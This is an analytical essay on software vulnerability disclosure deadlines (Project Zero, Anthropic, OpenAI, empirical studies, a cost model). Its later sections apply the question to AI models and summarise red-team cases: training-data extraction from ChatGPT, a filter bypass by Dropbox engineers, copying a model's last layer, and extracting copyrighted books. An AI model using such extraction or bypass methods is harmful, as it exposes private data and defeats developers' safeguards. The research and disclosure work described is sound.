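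### Can vendors keep up?

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, and they had three worries about cutting the deadline immediately. It would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures. Vendors might also fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. And a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

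The gradual schedule mainly addresses the worry about unfixed flaws, and it gives vendors some time to avoid reaching the point where they would give up. It does little to change the order in which they fix flaws. Project Zero had already acknowledged under the old policy that some vendors prioritised its reports, and hoped that the problem would fade as other finders adopted deadlines. But even if every report has a 30-day deadline, a vendor with more reports than it can handle still has to choose which to fix first.

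The critics are most concerned about maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, often without pay. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The same article cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who runs disclosure at VulnCheck, thinks this is more than security teams can handle and that telling them to patch faster will not help.

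Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects were already meeting the future deadline. They had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, she wrote, except one that took 31. The team's public list is consistent with this, but it shows only nine closed reports for the Linux kernel and the font library FreeType, eight of which took 28 days or fewer. Companies also pay many of the kernel's developers. Project Zero sends carefully checked reports and often suggests a patch, so its experience is weak evidence of how a maintainer would cope with hundreds of reports of uneven quality from many finders.

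Ivan Milenkovic, of the security company Qualys, accepted that the vendors' objection was fair, but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, he also warned that organisations that patch monthly will now be slower than disclosure. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it gains when customers feel hurried. His argument is still sound where attackers are finding the same flaws, but where they are not, a deadline that maintainers cannot meet gives attackers information they would otherwise lack.

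### Anthropic and OpenAI as finders

AI companies have become large-scale finders themselves. Anthropic announced its cut from 90 days to 30 or 45 on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement. Reports made before the new year keep their 90 days, so a maintainer who hears of a serious flaw on 31 December 2026 will have until 31 March, while one who hears a day later will have until 31 January. (Silvanovich did not specify whether reports already open at Project Zero will keep their old deadlines when X falls.)

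Anthropic's deadlines will soon be shorter than Project Zero's, but they are more flexible. The company is keeping its 14-day extension and will negotiate dates for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. It also still waits after a patch to publish technical details, though it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. Waiting makes sense only if some attackers need the published explanation, which is hard to reconcile with Silvanovich's view that attackers learn everything from the patch at once.

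To help maintainers cope with the volume, Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and tries to agree on a pace with them before sending many reports to one project. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. Outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, so it is unclear how many reports like these will have a deadline.

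Anthropic has also missed its existing deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had gone unpublished for more than 90 days and that 168 more would do so within a month. With the 30 extra days Anthropic granted in November, a serious flaw reported on 1 March 2026 and due for publication on 30 May would come out in mid-December, about 290 days after the report. A deadline that passes for months without consequences works much like an open-ended embargo. Anthropic did not explain the delay, but it may have wanted to spare overworked maintainers.

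OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers how the company reports flaws to others, states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI introduced the policy in June 2025, expecting AI systems to find many more flaws. The company normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, among other reasons, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor cannot be reached, or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence.

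OpenAI's policy resembles rain forest puppy's RFPolicy of 2000, in which the finder also judged whether the vendor was making a fair effort. OpenAI may eventually publish, but neither the vendor nor the public knows when. For the bug reported on 1 March 2026, its policy would give no date for the table.

Having no fixed deadline has advantages when many organisations must act together. The response to the PHP flaws lasted two months and involved maintainers, hosting companies and several governments. A 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through, though Project Zero might have granted an exception for a case that large. OpenAI later proposed a five-stage process for such flaws, in which the maintainers decide who gets early warning. It also asked maintainers and researchers how long disclosure periods should be, so it may still adopt a fixed deadline.

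### Should severity set the date?

Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws, whereas Project Zero gives the same time for all. Silvanovich says vendors may reasonably decide to leave minor flaws unfixed, but she argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

Simple arithmetic supports her up to a point. Let *h* be the harm attackers could do in one day with an unpatched flaw. Let *p* be the chance that they use it that day if it is still secret, and *q* the chance if the details are public. The expected harm is *p* × *h* for another day of secrecy and *q* × *h* for a day of publicity, so secrecy is better when *p* is smaller than *q*, whatever the value of *h*. Severity would matter only if it changed *p* or *q*. It might, because attackers have more reason to look for serious flaws and to exploit them once published.

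But this calculation takes the date of the patch as given, and a deadline is meant to change that date. A maintainer with twenty reports and time to fix five this week should start with the ones that could do the most harm. If every report gets the same number of days, the maintainer may instead fix a minor flaw due on Monday before a serious one due on Friday. Shorter deadlines for serious flaws encourage the maintainer to fix those first.

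Each rule therefore suits the finder that uses it. Project Zero says it reports only serious flaws, so it loses little by treating them alike. Anthropic reports thousands of flaws, from minor to critical, often to small projects, so maintainers need to know which to fix first.

The disadvantage of Anthropic's rule is that someone has to decide how severe each flaw is, which can lead to the kind of negotiation Project Zero wants to avoid. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a serious flaw as moderate gets 15 more days to fix it.

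## Do deadlines make vendors fix faster, and do they put users at risk?

Project Zero argues that its deadline makes vendors work faster and that publishing a few unfixed flaws does users little harm. Vendors usually meet the deadline, but it is harder to show that they would have been slower without it. The harm to users depends on what attackers already know.

### Project Zero's record

By 29 July 2025 Google Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch. It therefore counts 95.5% as fixed in time. Since 13 February 2015, when vendors could first get 14 extra days, the results have been:

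| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

These totals leave out flaws that vendors refused to fix. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, counted 14 refusals among 376 reports from 2019 to 2021.

Subtracting the later figures from the lifetime totals leaves 204 flaws from before the grace period, of which Project Zero published 35 unfixed, or 17%. Most of the fall from 17% to 3% comes from the change in the rule, since a patch on day 95 counted as a miss in 2014 and as a success a year later. The share of flaws that vendors had not fixed by day 90 fell only from 17% to 15.5%. This comparison may be a little unfair to vendors, because the option of 14 more days gives them less reason to finish by day 90. Later changes to the policy did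 not clearly raise the success rate either. Security Magazine quoted the team around the start of 2020 as putting it at 97.7%, slightly above the 2025 figure.

The best sign in these figures that the deadline matters is the number of flaws vendors fixed just after it. They missed the 90-day deadline on 298 flaws but fixed 238 of them (80%) in the next 14 days. At their average pace over the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about a quarter. Vendors were probably planning their releases around the deadline, though some of these patches would have come out in those two weeks anyway, because many vendors release patches once a month.

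Schoen also published the average number of days from report to patch, by the year of the report. The number of flaws is in brackets.

| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 63 (13) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 87 (18) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 22 (13) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 22 (8) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 54 (35) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 54 (87) | 52 (63) |

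The overall average time to fix fell by 15 days in two years, but about two thirds of the fall comes from the "others", a changing group of some 40 vendors and projects, including Adobe and Zoom. Schoen warns that their improvement may only reflect a change in what the team chose to study. With the 2019 mix of reports held constant, the average for the four named vendors falls from 68 days to 62. That improvement is small, and the 2021 figure is based on 49 flaws.

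### Why the record cannot show that deadlines work

Project Zero gave almost every vendor the same deadline, so there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. The averages also start in 2019, five years after the policy began. Schoen suspects that vendors sped up partly because disclosure policies had become standard across the industry and partly because vendors learned from one another. Either could have happened without Project Zero's deadline.

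Project Zero has offered two examples that come closer to a before-and-after comparison. One vendor became 40% faster at responding to flaws in the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Comparing the same product over time is better than comparing averages across different products. But Project Zero chose the examples and did not name the vendors, and seven years is long enough for a company to improve for other reasons.

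Google is also an unusual finder because it is a large company whose reports vendors trust. Schoen concedes that its reports may get faster treatment than other people's. An unknown researcher who copied the 90-day deadline might not get the same results.

A faster response to Project Zero does not necessarily mean a faster response overall. Suppose a vendor can fix ten flaws a month and receives twenty reports, two of them from Project Zero. If it fixes those two first, as some vendors do, Project Zero's figures improve, but the vendor still fixes only ten flaws a month and gets to the ones other people reported later. The missing evidence is how long vendors take to fix flaws reported without a deadline, which Schoen asked them to publish.

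There is better evidence about how a deadline could work. Browsers are partly open source, which let Schoen separate the time spent writing a patch from the time spent getting it to users:

| Browser | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit (Apple) | 11.6 | 61.1 |

WebKit's developers wrote their patches in less than two weeks, but users then waited two months for them. The delay weakened the embargo, because anyone could study the patches in the public code before users had them. A vendor in this position can meet a shorter deadline by releasing updates more often, without writing patches any faster. Chrome, for example, moved from a six-week release cycle to a four-week one.

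### Flaws that became public before a patch

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) has the comparison group that Project Zero lacks. It combines records from CERT/CC with records from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Some of the flaws in these records became public before the vendor had a patch, and others stayed secret until it did.

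They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. The model allows that chance to change on the day the flaw becomes public, and it accounts for the flaw's severity and whether the software is open source. Publication raised the daily chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 42. They estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by about 35 days. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the gain at almost 29 days.

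A plot on the blog Shape of Code (2016), which uses data from the same research for 2001 to 2003, gives the opposite impression, because flaws that had become public appear to have waited longer for a patch. Such a plot is misleading unless it allows for timing. A flaw that becomes public on day 50 without a patch has already waited 50 days, while a flaw that the vendor fixes on day 10 can no longer become public unpatched. Slow cases are therefore overrepresented among public flaws. The hazard model avoids this by treating a flaw as public only after it is published.

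The study cannot correct for everything. It would understate the effect of publicity if finders tended to publish when a vendor was being slow, and overstate it if they tended to publish simple flaws that were quick to fix.

The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. A vendor that hurries to avoid publication on day 90 would not appear in the data as a case of disclosure. The data also come from a time when most vendors had no established process for handling reports. A vendor that already has a security team and monthly releases may have less room to speed up.

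Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues thought this might reflect CERT/CC's closer contacts with vendors or the value of its analysis. This suggests that some of Project Zero's success comes from its reputation and the quality of its reports.

### What is the best deadline?

Finders shouldn't necessarily publish at once, even if publication makes vendors hurry. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model the trade-off between faster fixes and risk to users. A public body such as CERT/CC first sets a deadline *T*, and the vendor then chooses the day *s* to release a patch.

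Waiting makes the patch cheaper to produce. Let *C*(*s*) be its cost, which falls as *s* rises. Users' expected losses, *L*(*s*, *T*), grow the longer they go without a patch. Before the deadline they lose something only if attackers find the flaw for themselves, and after it every attacker knows. The vendor bears only a fraction *λ* of those losses, for example because some customers leave. So the vendor minimises

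*C*(*s*) + *λL*(*s*, *T*)

while society would like to minimise

*C*(*s*) + *L*(*s*, *T*).

Because *λ* is less than one, the vendor generally patches later than it should. The public body can choose *T* but not *s*, and a deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a patch on day *s* costs $3.6 million divided by *s*, which is $120,000 on day 30 and $60,000 on day 60. Users lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses.

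- With no deadline, each day of delay costs the vendor $100. It waits until another day would save it less than that, which happens at about day 190.
- Society counts the full $1,000 a day, so it would prefer a patch on day 60.
- After publication, each day of delay costs the vendor $1,000, a tenth of $10,000. At that price the vendor also prefers day 60.

A deadline between day 60 and day 190 makes the vendor release its patch exactly on the deadline. The vendor misses a deadline before day 60 because it would rather accept some losses after publication than pay for a faster patch.

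| Deadline | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | $60,000 | $600,000 | $660,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $330,000 | $390,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| None | Day 190 | $19,000 | $190,000 | $209,000 |

In this example, the best deadline is 60 days. Immediate publication is the worst choice, because it tells attackers about the flaw without getting the patch out any earlier than a 60-day deadline would. Having no deadline is also bad, because the vendor then ignores nine tenths of the harm. A deadline 30 days too short costs $270,000, compared with $10,000 for one 30 days too long. The size of that gap depends on the assumption that losses rise tenfold after publication, but some gap will exist whenever publication makes attacks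 much more likely.

If we change the numbers so that only a twentieth of users' losses reach the vendor, the vendor does not patch before about day 85 whatever the deadline, and the best deadline is 85 days. So a short deadline works worst on a vendor that cares little about its users.

Suppose attackers find secret flaws more often, so that users lose $2,000 a day during the embargo instead of $1,000. The best patch date for society would then be day 42. But the vendor's costs after publication have not changed, so it still will not patch before day 60, and 60 days remains the best deadline. If patches also cost a quarter as much to produce, the vendor would be willing to release one on day 30, and a 30-day deadline would be best.

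In the model, more frequent rediscovery alone does not justify shorter deadlines, such as those Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November 2026, if vendors are already working as fast as a deadline can make them. The stronger argument for the cuts, which Anthropic makes more briefly in the statement ITPro quotes, is that AI models can now help write the fixes.

Arora and colleagues also extended the model to let the vendor choose the quality of its patch. They found that a longer deadline does not always improve that quality, which bears on vendors' common objection that short deadlines lead to bad patches. In another extension, some users can protect themselves once they hear of a flaw, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. The public body can then set a shorter deadline, but users who cannot protect themselves may end up worse off.

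The model covers one flaw and one vendor at a time, and in it the public body knows everyone's costs. A finder who sets one deadline for all vendors doesn't know those costs, and a maintainer with a hundred reports cannot fix each as if it were the only one.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and got very different answers.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. They found that 15% to 20% were reported independently by more than one person within a year. For Android, the rate was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

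*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to the vendor when the collection's owners acquired them. It measured how long it took for somebody else to make each flaw public. About 5.7% became public within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. The average flaw stayed unknown for almost seven years.

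The difference comes largely from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward, in products that many others were searching at the same time, so it is not surprising that people often found the same flaws. The people who built the RAND collection wanted flaws that would last, so they had reason to prefer obscure ones. Ablon and Bogart also could not see rediscoveries that stayed secret, such as any by a foreign intelligence service, so their figure is a minimum for rediscovery by anyone.

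The case for deadlines depends heavily on which estimate is right. Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. If each had stayed secret for 90 days, somebody else would have found fewer than 20 of them in that time at the RAND rate, or about 385 at the Android rate. Project Zero published 60 without a patch. If the true figure were 20, the team would have revealed more flaws to attackers than attackers could have found during the embargo. If it were 385, the harm from publishing those 60 would seem small compared with the benefit of getting the rest fixed sooner.

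The Android rate is probably more relevant to Project Zero, which also studies popular products that many others examine. But that rate counts all rediscoveries, and most people who report bugs to Google are not attackers. Neither study measured how often attackers find a flaw that a defender has already reported, which is the number needed for a deadline policy.

Both studies also cover people who searched mostly by hand or with the automated tools of the time. AI models make searching easier, and people who use the same few models may be more likely to find the same flaws than people with different training and habits.

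The rise in duplicate reports at Google since 2023 is consistent with both effects. Google also says the average report is now three times as long, because people use AI agents to write reports as well as to find bugs. Some of the duplicates therefore probably come from many people pointing similar agents at the same product. Embargoes are still at risk, though, because attackers can do the same. On the day Anthropic shortened its deadlines, Google's threat researchers described an exposed server that held an attacker's system for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which its makers had named exploit_agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

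*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between a vendor, its users and a hacker, in which the vendor reveals a flaw by releasing an update. In this model, revealing the flaw can be the best policy only if the hacker could easily find unknown flaws anyway. If finding them is hard, the update mainly helps the hacker attack users who do not install it.

The rediscovery rate may not keep rising, however. If defenders use models to find and fix most of the easy flaws in a product, the remaining ones may be hard for anyone to find. The rate could then fall again for well-studied software while staying high for small projects whose easy flaws nobody has fixed.

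### What attackers do after publication

Studies of attacks support parts of both sides' arguments. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. On average, flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret or that were public but unpatched. When a vendor released a patch for a flaw that had not been public, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This fits Project Zero's view that attackers learn where to look from the patch itself.

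Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure, far longer than any embargo that Project Zero or CERT/CC allows. These early attacks were few and probably aimed at chosen victims. Disclosure let many more attackers use the flaws, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

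These results don't isolate the effect of publishing a flaw that has no patch. Flaws are often published on the same day as their patches, so part of the rise is due to attackers targeting people who were slow to install the patch. Attackers were also already using the 18 flaws, and Project Zero would now set a seven-day deadline for flaws like these.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closer to testing disclosure policy by comparing attacks on flaws that finders had published in full with attacks on flaws that had gone through a more limited process. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that spread to more targets, although the total number of attacks stayed about the same. The effect was larger when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps because defenders were too busy to keep up. This is worrying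 because the number of reports is now rising so fast.

### Does publishing a few unfixed flaws help attackers?

Google Project Zero maintains that publishing an unfixed flaw after a missed deadline makes almost no difference to users' safety in the short term. It argues that breaking into a modern phone or browser usually takes a chain of flaws, and the team typically publishes only one of them. An attacker able to build the rest of the chain and make it reliable could probably find a replacement for the published flaw, or use one from the past few weeks that users have not yet patched. Less skilled attackers tend to wait for flaws that are easy to exploit, or for a finished exploit to leak. Vendors usually release a patch soon after they miss the deadline, and defenders who know about the flaw are more likely to notice an attack. The team says that attackers reuse the flaws it publishes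 unfixed no more often than those it publishes after a patch.

This is a plausible account of the flaws that Project Zero mostly studied before 2025. But the team has not published the rates of reuse it relies on, and it admits that it can't know for sure whether attackers had already found a flaw. Also, in February 2022 vendors had still not fixed eight of the flaws reported since 2019 whose deadlines had passed. Flaws that attackers can use without chaining them to others are different. For example, attackers soon used the Windows Help Centre flaw that Tavis Ormandy published in 2010, before Project Zero existed.

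The claim that deadlines work is also in some tension with the claim that publication doesn't help attackers. In the example above, the vendor hurries only because publication increases its users' losses. If publishing a flaw didn't help attackers, those losses would not rise, and the vendor would have no reason to prefer a patch on day 60 to one on day 190. Project Zero can answer that vendors hurry to avoid embarrassment, which costs them money even if nobody attacks. That is probably true of Apple and Microsoft, but less likely to be true of a small company whose customers never read security news. For such a vendor, the deadline may only work if publication puts users at risk.

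Project Zero's argument is weaker now than when the team made it, because it depends on attackers needing time and skill to turn a bug report into a working attack. If models can turn a patch into an exploit at once, as the team now assumes, they can presumably build one more easily from Project Zero's detailed technical report. Publishing an unfixed flaw would then help the many attackers who previously could not have built the exploit themselves. The team could reply that these attackers can now find their own flaws too, but finding a flaw in well-tested software is still harder than reading a description of one.

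The claim also covers only "a small number" of flaws, and the number may not stay small. Of the four vendors in Schoen's yearly figures, only Linux took less than 30 days on average. If Apple and Microsoft worked no faster in 2028 than in 2021, Project Zero would probably publish most of the flaws it reports to them before they were fixed. At several new flaws a week, it could reveal more unfixed flaws in a year than in the decade to July 2025. The number therefore depends largely on how much AI has sped up the vendors' own work. The 60-day deadline will provide some evidence of this during 2027, before the team cuts it to 30 days.

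## Which AI safety findings resemble software vulnerabilities?

A disclosure deadline suits most software flaws because four conditions usually hold:

1. The vendor can fix the flaw, so it can make use of a period of silence.
2. Attackers may find the flaw too, so the silence becomes riskier the longer it lasts.
3. Users can protect themselves once they know, by installing a patch or switching off the faulty feature.
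4. Publication does more good than harm in the long run. Attackers will use some of the published flaws, but vendors fix the rest sooner and programmers learn from one another's mistakes.

A security hole in an AI product meets all four conditions, for the same reasons any other bug does. Other kinds of findings about AI meet only some of them.

Anyone with an account may come across a harmful behaviour of a public model, so attackers can find it too. The developer may not be able to fix it, however. Cattell and colleagues point out that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose, all of which take longer than correcting a line of code. Customers can stop using the model for the affected task, but that option isn't open to a person whose loan application it has unfairly rejected.

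A developer can't patch a dangerous capability, and the people who need a warning about it often don't use the model. For example, if a model is good at breaking into computers, a hospital needs the warning even if it has never used the model.

Evidence about a developer's conduct is mainly of use to customers, regulators and the public, not to attackers.

| Finding | Can the developer fix it? | Might attackers find it too? | Can people protect themselves once told? | Does publication do more good than harm in the long run? |
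|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole in an AI product | Yes, with a patch | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Harmful behaviour of a model | Often only in part | Yes, once the model is public | Some users can, other people often can't | Usually, though details may help attackers |
| Dangerous capability | No, but it can limit access | Yes, once the model is public or a rival has a similar one | Specialist defenders can, given time | Depends on how much the report teaches attackers |
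| Evidence about the developer's conduct | It can change its future conduct but not the past | Seldom matters | Customers and regulators can respond | Usually, apart from trade secrets and security details |

### Training data from ChatGPT

Researchers have already applied 90-day embargoes to AI models, which gives some evidence of what developers do with the time.

On 11 July 2023, while working on an unrelated paper, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT reacted strangely to a certain kind of prompt. On 31 July he and his colleagues compared its output with a public collection of internet text and found long passages that matched word for word. ChatGPT had memorised parts of its training data and was repeating them. One passage contained somebody's real email address and phone number.

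Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than ten thousand passages of training data for about $200. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published the paper on 28 November, 90 days later.

Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to block the kind of prompt the team had used, but the block was incomplete. The Decoder seems to have still got the result through Microsoft's cloud service (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe how they and other engineers at Dropbox got past the filter in January 2024 with a variation that also worked on GPT-4, OpenAI's more advanced model. They told OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. It had extended the filter by 29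 January and let them publish on 19 March, before the 90 days were up.

These repairs changed the filter, but the memorised text stayed in the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (Nasr et al.) distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the underlying vulnerability. A developer can easily block one kind of prompt, but it is much harder to stop a model from memorising its training data or to be sure that no other prompt will extract it.

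The case also shows how others can rediscover a flaw in a public model. Dropbox had found a related weakness in April 2023 and published it that summer, and in early August several independent researchers noticed the same odd behaviour as Nasr. None of them realised that the output was training data, so the embargo kept only that fact secret. An attacker who had read the public posts could have discovered it by comparing the output with text from the internet.

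People whose details ChatGPT had memorised could do nothing to protect themselves before or after publication. Some had probably never used ChatGPT. Companies building products on such models could act on the paper, and the team advised them not to use the models for anything privacy-sensitive without extreme safeguards.

### Part of a model from OpenAI and Google

Several of the same researchers had known since 2020 of a way to copy a language model's last layer by sending the model queries. In October 2023 they realised that it would work on commercial models. The last layer is a small part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies keep the weights secret, along with the model's size, which the last layer helps to reveal.

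*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that the researchers tested in November 2023 with OpenAI's permission. In December, they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some that were not, in case a variation worked there. They probably sent the notices in the first days of the month, since the 90-day disclosure period had ended by early March. According to their blog post of the same title, Google responded at the end of the 90 days and OpenAI on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month.

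Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reported that they had copied the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on a version of GPT-3.5 would cost less than $2,000, but did not carry it out, to protect the model's weights. They published the sizes of three older models that OpenAI was retiring, but withheld the size of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. An outside evaluator might face a similar redaction. It was narrow, since readers still learned that the attack worked and that OpenAI had confirmed the result.

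Google and OpenAI restricted which options customers could combine in a query, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. More thorough fixes would have removed features with legitimate uses or required a less efficient model. Anthropic didn't need a fix because it had never offered one of the options the attack used.

Both companies acted around when the embargo ended, much like the vendors in Project Zero's figures who finished soon after day 90. This is only one case, and the companies may have needed the time, but it is the clearest sign so far that a deadline can determine how quickly an AI developer acts.

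Carlini and his colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their model-stealing attack beyond the last layer. Researchers have continued to work on such attacks, and *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines when, in theory, someone can copy a whole language model of a simpler kind just by querying it.

### Did a later embargo work any better?

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined memorised text from copyrighted books. On 9 September 2025 the researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that the companies' models could reproduce long passages, and said they would wait 90 days before publishing, citing Project Zero's policy. They had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3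 each reproduced more than 70% without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Most of their attempts with other books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

By late November Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, but this may have had nothing to do with the report, since companies often retire older models. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published in January 2026.

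This finding was most useful to authors and publishers. US judges in two copyright cases had noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The fixed publication date kept AI companies from choosing when their opponents in court would receive such evidence.

A. Feder Cooper co-wrote all three papers, and most of the people behind the first two worked at Google DeepMind. The cases therefore reflect the habits of a small group of well-connected researchers. OpenAI had employed one author of the 2024 paper, and Google was both the main finder and one of the vendors. Someone without those connections might have waited longer for OpenAI to reply to the same report.

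The cases also leave it unclear what counts as fixed. OpenAI extended its filter within five days of hearing from Dropbox. Most developers could easily meet a 90-day deadline if a filter is enough, but they would nearly always miss it if they had to remove the underlying weakness, since models still reproduced memorised text two years after Nasr's discovery. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether a problem had been fixed. Cattell and colleagues observe that a company can change a model without telling users which version they have, and outsiders then can't reproduce the problem. Models also vary in their answers, so a few failed attempts to reproduce a problem don't prove that it has gone.

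Project Zero's newest rule avoids this difficulty because Project Zero publishes on a set date whatever the vendor has done. That is probably the only workable kind of deadline for model behaviours, since a rule that depended on whether the developer had fixed the problem would lead to an argument over almost every report.

### Are the harms of AI harder to patch?

The sceptical argument predates all of these cases. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, fearing that people would use it to write fake news and fake reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a generator of fake news articles, partly so that defenders could study the threat. A student who had helped to replicate GPT-2 complained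 that OpenAI was waiting several months, when the delay before disclosing a software flaw was often about one month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides were relying on a poor comparison. They asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain most when they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain most when a solution exists and can spread easily.

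Software flaws do well on this test. Vendors can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway. Flaws in other fields do worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys.

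Shevlane and Dafoe expected many harms from AI to be more like the master key. Their example was criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no update can fix. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a phone company would have to monitor calls to use it, it would sometimes flag real people, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

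Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that attackers would discover much for themselves. In 2020 few people outside the AI research community could have had the original ideas in its papers, while companies that needed to prepare defences, such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers and might well have had those ideas already. Publication could then teach attackers more than defenders. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accepts the general point for the release of powerful models, but also calls it tentative because so many factors affect the balance.

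If they are right and no patch is possible, publishing on day 90 is about as dangerous as publishing on day one, which is a more basic problem with a deadline than the risk of publishing too soon. A software embargo makes publication safer because users receive a patch in the meantime. Without a patch, the finder might do better to publish a limited account at once, or never to publish the dangerous details.

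The simplest reply is that Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that helps people misuse AI, whereas many findings concern a defect in one company's model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can change it for everyone at once. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework, this favours disclosure, and in an appendix on unintended harms they say that a key solution is to fix the technology, perhaps before publication. OpenAI's five-day repair is an example. This reply doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't change copies that other people already have. Breitenbach and Wood found that their attack also worked on openly available models, and warned organisations that run such models themselves to arrange their own defences.

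Carlini and colleagues argue that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that attackers are likely to find the simple ones. Another research group found the same flaw as Carlini's group at about the same time. Shevlane and Dafoe would give this less weight than Carlini does, because they think each researcher should ask what rule the whole field should follow and ignore whether others are about to publish. But the separate discoveries are also evidence of how hard the flaw was to find, which affects how likely attackers are to find it. This evidence is much stronger in 2026 than it was in 2020, since many more people now understand these models and can ask an AI model to help them look for flaws.

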